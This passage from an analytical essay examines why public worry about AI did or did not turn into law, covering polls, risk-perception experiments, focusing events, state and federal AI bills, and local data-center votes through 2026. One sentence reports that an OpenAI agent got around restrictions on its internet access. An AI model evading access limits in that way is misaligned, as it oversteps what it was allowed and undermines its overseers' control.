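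The usefulness explanation assumes that people want each further improvement, but people who like the services they already have may see no reason to accept the next one. When some people in Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centers power services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, they replied that these already worked well and asked, "Why do we need more data centers?"

### Usefulness and fear in Germany

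A German survey asked directly about the usefulness of AI rather than inferring it from people's use of AI. On June 26–28, 2023, the polling institute FORSA telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the German government. *Understanding support for AI regulation* analyzes their answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links two answers when knowing one helps to predict the other.

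The key statement was that AI would make everyday life easier. The table shows how people felt about the danger, grouped by their answer to this statement. The last column is calculated from the study's published probabilities, and assumes that this belief affects support for rules only through people's opinion of the European Union's AI regulation.

| "AI will make everyday life easier" | See AI mainly as a risk | Strongly fear it will become uncontrollable | Want legal requirements for AI |
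|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 66% | 64% | 90% |
| Somewhat disagree | 49% | 43% | 90% |
| Somewhat agree | 26% | 23% | 90% |
| Strongly agree | 15% | 23% | 90% |

People who expected AI to make life easier were much less afraid of it, which is the best polling evidence that AI's usefulness explains the lack of public alarm. But they were just as likely as everyone else to want legal requirements.

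The study also measures how much each answer contributes to the others. It groups people by their answer to one question, then divides the variance between the groups by the total variance in the answers to another question. On this measure, the belief that AI makes life easier accounts for 41.0% of the variance in the fear of losing control and 0.0% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 41.0% may overstate how well one answer predicts the other. If we score the answers from 1 to 4, the study's probabilities imply that the belief accounts for only about 12% of the differences in fear between individuals, though that is still a fairly strong connection for two survey questions.

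The study cannot show which belief comes first. In the network, the arrow runs from seeing AI as a risk or an opportunity to expecting it to make life easier, but the usefulness explanation requires the opposite order. These arrows are not reliable evidence of cause, because the same answers can often fit a network with some arrows reversed. Still, the order in the network is quite plausible, since someone who is frightened of AI may not want to admit that it could help with tasks such as shopping.

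The 0.0% is also less informative than it seems, because about 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements, which left little disagreement for any belief to explain. Respondents said only whether such requirements should exist, not what they would give up for them. Quinnipiac's question did include a tradeoff, slower development, and 86% accepted it, but most people would not notice slower development in their own lives.

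People's opinions of the European regulation, their politics, and whether they had recently seen AI in the media all predicted support for legal requirements. Even among people who thought the regulation was too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. Only about 23% of all respondents had heard of the regulation, so most Germans wanted AI to be subject to law without knowing that the European Union was already writing one.

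By the study's estimates, about 70% of Germans agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Two months later, in the American poll, 72% of voters wanted AI to slow down, so widespread worry in 2023 was not limited to the United States.

### Rich and poor countries

The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their concerns for the next five years. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. That share is much higher than Cygnal's 1%, partly because respondents could name more than one concern and partly because they were not asked what had decided their vote. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

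Countries differed widely on whether AI would make society better or worse. People in the United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Public First did not poll people in China, so its results cannot show whether they share American worries about AI.

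GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will bring economic growth and opportunities, and the pessimism in rich ones to fears for office and entry-level jobs. This seems to support the usefulness explanation, but that explanation is usually about benefits people already enjoy, whereas a Nigerian who hopes AI will make her country richer is responding to a benefit she expects. If expectations matter more, people could become alarmed while the machines are still improving, as soon as they stop believing the improvements will help them.

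## What experiments show about the causes of concern

Germans who expected AI to make life easier were less afraid of it, but the survey could not show which belief came first. An experiment can show whether reading about AI's benefits reduces worry, because the researcher decides who reads what. Suppose she recruits 2,000 people, half of whom already worry about AI, and tosses a coin for each person to decide whether they read an article about its benefits. Each group will contain about 500 worriers. The groups will also have similar numbers of programmers, optimists and people in a bad mood, even if she never asks about these things. Chance could easily make the share of worriers differ by two or three percentage points between the groups, but rarely by more than four or five. If the share is ten points lower among those who read the article, the article is almost certainly the reason.

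In experiments about AI itself, researchers have tested whether one worry displaces another and which rules people prefer. Most of the experimental support for the usefulness explanation comes from studies of other technologies, and the support for the gradualness explanation comes from studies of climate change. The disagreement explanation has hardly any experimental support.

### Benefits lower perceived risk

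When people keep using something despite serious dangers, it is usually beneficial, since they would probably ban it if it were useless. Yet people who think something has great benefits tend to think its risks are small. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggested in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the thing. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, "affect" being the psychologists' word for feeling.

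If people use a mental shortcut to judge risks and benefits, they should rely on it more when they are hurried. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and half of them had only about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the correlations for single items are very imprecise, but 19 of the 23 were more negative in the hurried group, as predicted.

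The second experiment relates more closely to the usefulness explanation. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read texts that described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, and rated everything again. Those who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits, which the text had not discussed, from 5.25 to 6.02.

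Many students did not respond this way. Only half of the texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction. Even when one did, the other rating moved as predicted only 45% of the time.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not discuss.

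| Text | Rating it did not discuss | Change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

The evidence for the usefulness explanation is in the top two rows. People who read about high benefits lowered their estimate of the risk by 0.62 points, but people who read about low benefits also lowered theirs slightly. The difference between the two groups is about half a point out of ten. Benefits do reassure people, but an effect this small would not calm a frightened person.

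The second row is surprising because the affect heuristic predicts that a technology will seem more dangerous when people think its benefits are low. The texts convinced people that the benefits were smaller but did not make them more afraid. If AI is similar, people who stop believing in its benefits will not become alarmed for that reason alone, though they may become less willing to tolerate a risk they already see.

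Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither experiment proves feelings cause the effect. Some participants may have understood "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". A lower risk rating from them would mean they liked the technology more, and they might fear an accident as much as before.

Neither team asked about AI, but two surveys from 2024 did. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,100 people in Germany, found the same inverse relationship between the risks and benefits people see in AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* found it among both experts and the public. In both surveys, people's overall opinion of AI was more closely related to the benefits they saw than to the risks. Like the earlier German poll, however, these surveys cannot establish cause.

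In at least one related experiment on AI, reported in PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that this would benefit its workers overall. As the chance fell, women's support for the plan fell more sharply than men's. However, a lower chance of benefit also meant a higher chance of harm, so the experiment cannot show how much support depended on the plan's usefulness and how much on fear of losing out. It also measured support only for one company's decision, and someone could support that decision while worrying about AI in general.

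### A lake that stops freezing

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people take a slow trend more seriously when they see it as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. They told Americans about an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

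In an analysis of 766 people, those who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, and those who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although it had not seen any temperatures. A test with records from five real lakes and 235 people had a similar result, with average ratings of 7.8 for the lake group and 6.7 for the temperature group.

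The researchers suspected that people looking at the lake graph saw a sudden change that was not there. In another experiment, with 392 people, 73% of those who saw a lake graph and 56% of those who saw a temperature graph said the pattern had changed abruptly at some point, although all the graphs showed steady trends. People who thought they saw an abrupt change also rated the effect of climate change higher, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to see one.

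A simple statistical model made much the same mistake. It treats every year as equally likely to be a turning point at first, then compares the years using this rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(change after year *i* | data) ∝ P(data up to year *i* | old pattern) × P(data after year *i* | new pattern)

Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so the model can attribute a few warm winters to ordinary variation, and it spreads the probability of a turning point over many years. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so when frozen winters become rare, the model can't attribute the change to the same kind of variation and tends to settle on a few likely turning points. When the researchers made the model assume that temperatures vary less than they really do, it also found sharper turning points in the temperature data.

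People may also care more about a frozen lake than a number because they can imagine losing the skating. The researchers tested this with 200 people by relabeling the same yes-or-no graph "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The less emotional labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was obvious. The final version of the study, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), stresses that neither display relies on misleadingly selected data, because both reflect equivalent trends.

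None of the participants saw anything about machines, so applying this result to AI is an inference. An equivalent experiment might show some people a model's average test score rising from 40% to 70%, and show others a list of jobs the model could not do last year but can do now. If the effect carries over, the list should worry people more than the scores.

The lake result may not carry over fully to intelligent machines. People could explain away the computer's victory at chess, but not a lake that has stopped freezing. Participants also saw eighty years of data in two minutes, whereas people who live through a slow change can get used to it. Even the temperature graph produced an average rating of 6.6, so people were not calm when they saw a gradual trend all at once. The experiment with smoke in a waiting room did not involve intelligent machines either, and it tested how people react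 to each other more than how they react to gradual change.

### The missing experiment on expert agreement

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people read different accounts of how much experts agree about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their own beliefs and how arguments about safety affected them. It can help explain why experts disagree, but not how their disagreement affects anyone else.

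Psychologists have tested the effects of telling people that experts agree about climate change, typically by saying that 97% of climate scientists think people are warming the planet. These experiments are a poor comparison for AI. An experimenter can truthfully correct someone who thinks climate scientists are divided, but would have to acknowledge that AI researchers do disagree about extinction. The climate message is also about whether a danger exists, whereas the disagreement explanation is about whether a machine can be conscious.

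The experiment would be fairly easy to run on AI. One group could read that the typical AI researcher sees a 70% chance of machines with subjective experience by 2100, and the other that researchers disagree and some think such machines may well never exist. Both statements fit the 2024 survey of researchers. If about half the participants were worried to begin with, groups of about 1,570 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share who were worried. Paying each participant 40 cents, as Liu and colleagues did, would cost about $1,250 before fees. If the groups turned out equally worried, it would be hard to argue that disagreement among researchers explains how most people feel.

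### Extinction stories and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, as some critics claim. The researchers ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

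The headlines about catastrophe worked, though only modestly. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effect on present harms was inconsistent:

- In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five.
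- In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict.
- In the third and largest, the same impact rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. The 0.42-point drop narrowly missed it. They found no consistent evidence of distraction, but this does not show that distraction never happens.

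People in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. This helps explain why someone can tell a pollster that AI may threaten human survival but talk about jobs when asked what worries them.

The experiments are a good test of whether fear of one danger reduces a person's fear of another. But participants could give both dangers a high rating, whereas front-page space is limited, so stories about extinction could displace stories about discrimination without changing how anyone rates either danger. The experiments also didn't test whether everyday concerns, such as the price of groceries, compete with concern about AI.

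One group read only good news, which is close to what a test of the usefulness explanation requires. But Hoes and Gilardi were studying distraction, and they report in detail only the effects of the headlines about catastrophe. In the earlier experiments they also asked how important other social issues were and invited people to sign a petition. Those responses would be closer measures of salience and political action than ratings of what AI might do.

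Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers think this is because people avoid thoughts of death and underestimate exponential growth, and they note that extinction has no obvious connection to a person's own life. The test supports the ranking better than it supports these explanations. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they wanted to know what would persuade people to act. A message can do that without making anyone more certain that the danger is real.

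### Hearing the argument in person

Some people may be calm because they have never heard the case for worrying. *Paper Summary*, a post about research on American and Dutch adults, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in which participants saw media items about human extinction from AI. Afterward, between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item, raised their estimate of the danger.

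This measure counts everyone whose estimate rose, but some people give a different number when asked the same question twice. If half the participants repeated their first answer and the rest were equally likely to go up or down, 25% would go up even if the item had no effect. The best items clearly exceeded 25%, but the worst may have had no effect.

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or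 permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%. Most people (54) gave the same answer as before, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who said they had known little about the subject changed their answers the most.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down |
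|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If people had only been answering carelessly, about as many answers would have gone down as up, so something at the event probably changed them. But without a control group, Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the mood of the room or a wish to agree with the speaker. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree but does not remove it. A better design would have invited twice as many people and randomly sent half of them to a talk on something else.

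The audience was also unusual in that its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed even before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the event looks more persuasive than it was.

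The pattern in the table has a weakness, because people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might decide she had known less than she thought, and would then count as a newcomer partly because the talk had impressed her. The result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, which is too few to conclude that knowledge prevents alarm.

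Hoes and Gilardi provide better evidence that warnings raise concern, because they had a control group and thousands of participants. Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether they were still more worried a month later.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

People may worry about AI and still refuse rules that would slow down something they want. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, the political scientists who wrote *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people prefer when goals conflict. In December 2025 they gave 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal combined three features at random:

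- its aim was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- either governments or technology firms would write the rules
- the rules would be either national or international.

In this conjoint experiment, each person chose one option from each of nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice.

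People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation, about four times the difference for either of the other features. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people could not choose between aims. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to distinguish reliably from chance.

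People who saw AI as risky preferred safety over innovation more strongly. This part of the study compared people who already held different views, so it cannot show that fear causes the preference. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional job cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, which could matter if legislators mostly listen to people like them.

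The results count against the idea that people value AI's benefits so much that they reject limits on it, although about 40% of choices still favored innovation when it conflicted with safety. But respondents were giving up innovation only in the abstract. They could choose safety every time without losing a chatbot they used or paying more for anything. They also had to choose one of the two proposals, so their choices do not show whether they wanted new rules this year or had ever thought about them before. A harder test would add a personal drawback to each proposal, such as a monthly charge or a year's delay to a service the respondent already wants.

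## How events and political conflict changed concern and law

In the last experiment, people choosing between hypothetical proposals usually preferred safety to innovation. To pass a real proposal, politicians have to spend time on AI that they could spend on other issues. Political scientists have long studied what makes politicians take up one issue over another.

### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

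John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, thought officials often ignore the statistics about a problem until a crisis or disaster forces them to look at it. Thomas Birkland then narrowed the idea so that researchers could test it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), who include Birkland, give his definition in *During Disaster*. A potential focusing event:

- happens suddenly and fairly rarely
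- does harm, or reveals that harm is possible
- could hit a particular place or community hardest
- becomes known to the public and to policy makers at almost the same time.

The word "potential" is used because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change American law. On such divisive subjects, each side tries to make its own account of the problem dominate the debate. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

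DeLeo and colleagues write that a single event usually isn't enough to cause change, which is more likely when experience of the same problem accumulates. Kingdon thought change required three things at once: a problem that officials notice, a proposal that somebody has already worked out, and favorable politics.

Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that public attention to most American domestic problems rises and fades in five stages. In the first, only some experts and interest groups worry. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that someone can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they realize how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from something millions of people enjoy, as smog comes from cars. In the fourth, they become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. In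 the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs that governments set up while concern was high usually survive.

The usefulness explanation could therefore apply at a later stage. Even if the benefits of AI don't prevent people from becoming alarmed, they could matter once alarmed people discover that limits would take away something they like.

Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, because most people don't suffer enough from such problems to stay interested. AI would fit this pattern if it put only translators and illustrators out of work, but not if it threatened half of all office jobs.

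Downs relied on his own impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in 2,071 changes to US government organizations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

This result is less solid than it looks, because the first "decade" lasted under seven years and the last lasted twelve and a half. Adjusted for these lengths, changes in transportation, one of the five areas, fell from about 2.2 a year before the peak to 1.8 after it. Defense, welfare and education still support Downs's claim that governments rarely return fully to where they started.

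### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, fits only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The release was sudden, and members of Congress learned of it at about the same time as the public. But it did no obvious harm at first, and people could disagree about what harm it revealed.

Worry rose anyway. Pew Research Center asked Americans that December, and again the next August, how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%, and was still about 50% in 2025. This partly supports the gradualness explanation, since people became more worried after they could see a jump in ability. However, two surveys eight months apart cannot show whether opinion changed because of ChatGPT, the more capable GPT-4, or the public warnings made between the surveys.

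The first of those warnings came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the mild open letter of 2015. More than 30,000 people signed the new letter, asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter brought the idea of a pause into the news, but no major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

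In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made the danger much harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy, although the statement didn't commit them to any action.

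Policy did change that year. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers to report to the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic set up institutes to test advanced models. Any of these steps could be partly due to ChatGPT, to either letter, or to the company executives who were telling senators they wanted regulation.

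Kingdon's account helps explain why the European Union went further than Congress. EU officials had proposed an AI Act in 2021, so in 2023 lawmakers could add duties for the makers of general-purpose models to an existing bill, while Congress had no comparable bill ready. The EU adopted the act in 2024.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but parts of it survived, as Downs would expect. Lawmakers in both parties still use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers a bill should cover. The American testing institute also survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

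### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued over some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that the public might feel falsely secure if the law covered only large ones. This is a fair objection to the threshold, but it is a reason to add rules for small models as well. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not include the liability that developers had most disliked.

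Meanwhile, in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made a narrower demand in a public letter, asking for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. Such protection places little burden on a company unless it has something to hide, and lawmakers have found it much easier to accept than a pause. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and a draft bill released in June 2026 by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress would do so nationally.

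### The events of 2026

In spring 2026, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that attackers could exploit software flaws much faster. By early May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Trump administration was considering whether to require government clearance before companies released certain models. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, compared this to how regulators review drugs. Moreno had suggested roughly the same thing in 2019.

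Officials had the idea in response to a new ability rather than a disaster, which suggests that a visible jump in ability can alarm people in government before anyone is hurt. Their reaction is weak evidence about the public, most of whom never saw the previews.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits Birkland's definition better than ChatGPT did. It was sudden, it harmed a particular company, and the public learned of it within days. Yet Quinnipiac's polls showed that Americans were hardly more worried afterward about AI in their daily lives.

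On July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to accept independent audits and report incidents. The attack may have helped the bill's chances, but it did not produce the proposal. Two of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released the 269-page draft that preceded it on June 4, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

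The companies reacted faster than Congress. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and, by its own account in *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release planned for October.

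These pauses gave the signers of the 2023 letter part of what they asked for. They also show that the companies can stop when they want to, despite Vinge's argument that competition would prevent it. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and a company that loses customers to a rival may decide differently next time.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can take the other two steps without the cooperation of its competitors or a government.

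Trump refused to slow development, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord sets no legal penalty for companies that break it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

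The attack, the pauses, Amodei's essay and the president's response all came within three months, during an election campaign, so their effects are hard to separate. The order of events rules out only a few explanations. For example, the July attack could not have inspired the June draft.

### Why opponents of a law have the easier task

Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of getting through each of five steps: a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, the full Senate and the president. If the steps were independent, it would have about a 17% chance of becoming law (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). They aren't, but the example shows how a popular bill can fail when its opponents need to block it at only one step.

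In Utah, one letter from the White House was enough to stop an AI bill. HB 286, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The dispute does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

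Colorado is a less clear case. It passed an AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have caused the change, but legislators could also have had their own doubts about the original law.

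The industry faces the same difficulty when it wants a new law. Technology companies have asked Congress to override state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The order did not repeal any of those laws.

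Lobbying doesn't always work. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Money had mixed results in the elections. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent investors and an OpenAI cofounder, announced about $100 million when it launched in 2025. Mills reports that its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties, which makes it hard to say whether they won. Musk and other technology leaders gave hundreds of millions of dollars to Republican campaigns, according to a news summary in EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), but the Democrats took both houses of Congress. Some of that money probably had little to do with AI, since Musk has many reasons to prefer Republicans.

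### The case against regulation

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says the priority is a "harmonized national approach". States may define an AI product differently, or require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. A large company can hire lawyers in fifty states, but a small one may have to stop offering its service in some of them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports these arguments from a December debate.

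Others stress competition with other countries. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worries that conflicting laws could disrupt innovation when it matters most to American competitiveness (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Obernolte, who wants federal rules, also says they should keep the United States the global leader in AI.

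The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Nearly 94% of the benefit thus depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. He also counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

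The companies that complain about fifty different rulebooks have a reasonable point, and they are not simply asking for no rules. But their complaint supports having one rule, which could be as strict as the strictest state's. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC proposed nearly the same thing in the debate with Schruers. Fiefia, who also took part, would leave catastrophic risks to Congress and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to freezing state laws even temporarily, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

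Rivalry with China can also favor more rules. In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had linked a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a month of the Times story, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip limits to the annual defense bill.

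More than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, no federal law had been passed in response. One reason the government limited chip exports but not training is that the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, while no agency had the power to stop a company from training a model. Another is that limits on chips slow down a rival, whereas limits on training slow down American companies.

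### What the rules require

Governments have made binding rules for developers, but most of these rules require disclosure rather than restraint. The fine shown in the table for the FRONTIER Act comes from the June 2026 draft.

| Measure | What developers must do | Largest fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Document models, and assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
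| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Accept independent audits, report incidents | $1 million per violation per day | Before the House |
| White House accord | Maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor | None | Signed, but voluntary |

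A company with €20 billion in revenue could owe the European Union €600 million. The same company might treat New York's fine as a business expense, since a risky release expected to earn $50 million would still leave it with $49 million after the fine for a first violation. None of these measures limits how capable a model may be. The closest any of them comes to limiting what companies may release is the European Commission's power to order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

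States also regulate how people use AI. Illinois, for example, has laws on biometric data and on AI in employment. Such laws can prevent much harm, but they don't limit what companies can build.

### Local votes on data centers

Opponents of AI have had their clearest victories in local votes. In March 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five local measures on data centers for the year. By October, Ballotpedia (2026) had counted 49 in 13 states. These counts are a better indicator of political attention than a poll, because putting a question on the ballot takes work.

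The trend began before the attack on Hugging Face. On April 7, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure to give residents a vote on tax districts worth over $10 million. Cities use these districts to support data centers, among other projects. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls the measure the first of its kind. In Monterey Park, California, voters banned data centers. Nobody formally campaigned against the ban because the developer had already withdrawn.

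On November 3, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*, describes it as a town that approved data centers, but according to Mills its voters only rejected a proposal for extra review, which is a weaker endorsement.

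The result shows that opponents of data centers usually win once they get a vote. It does not mean that 98% of American towns would refuse one, because a town where nobody minds a data center is unlikely to hold a vote. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek that the places that voted for restrictions did not divide much by party.

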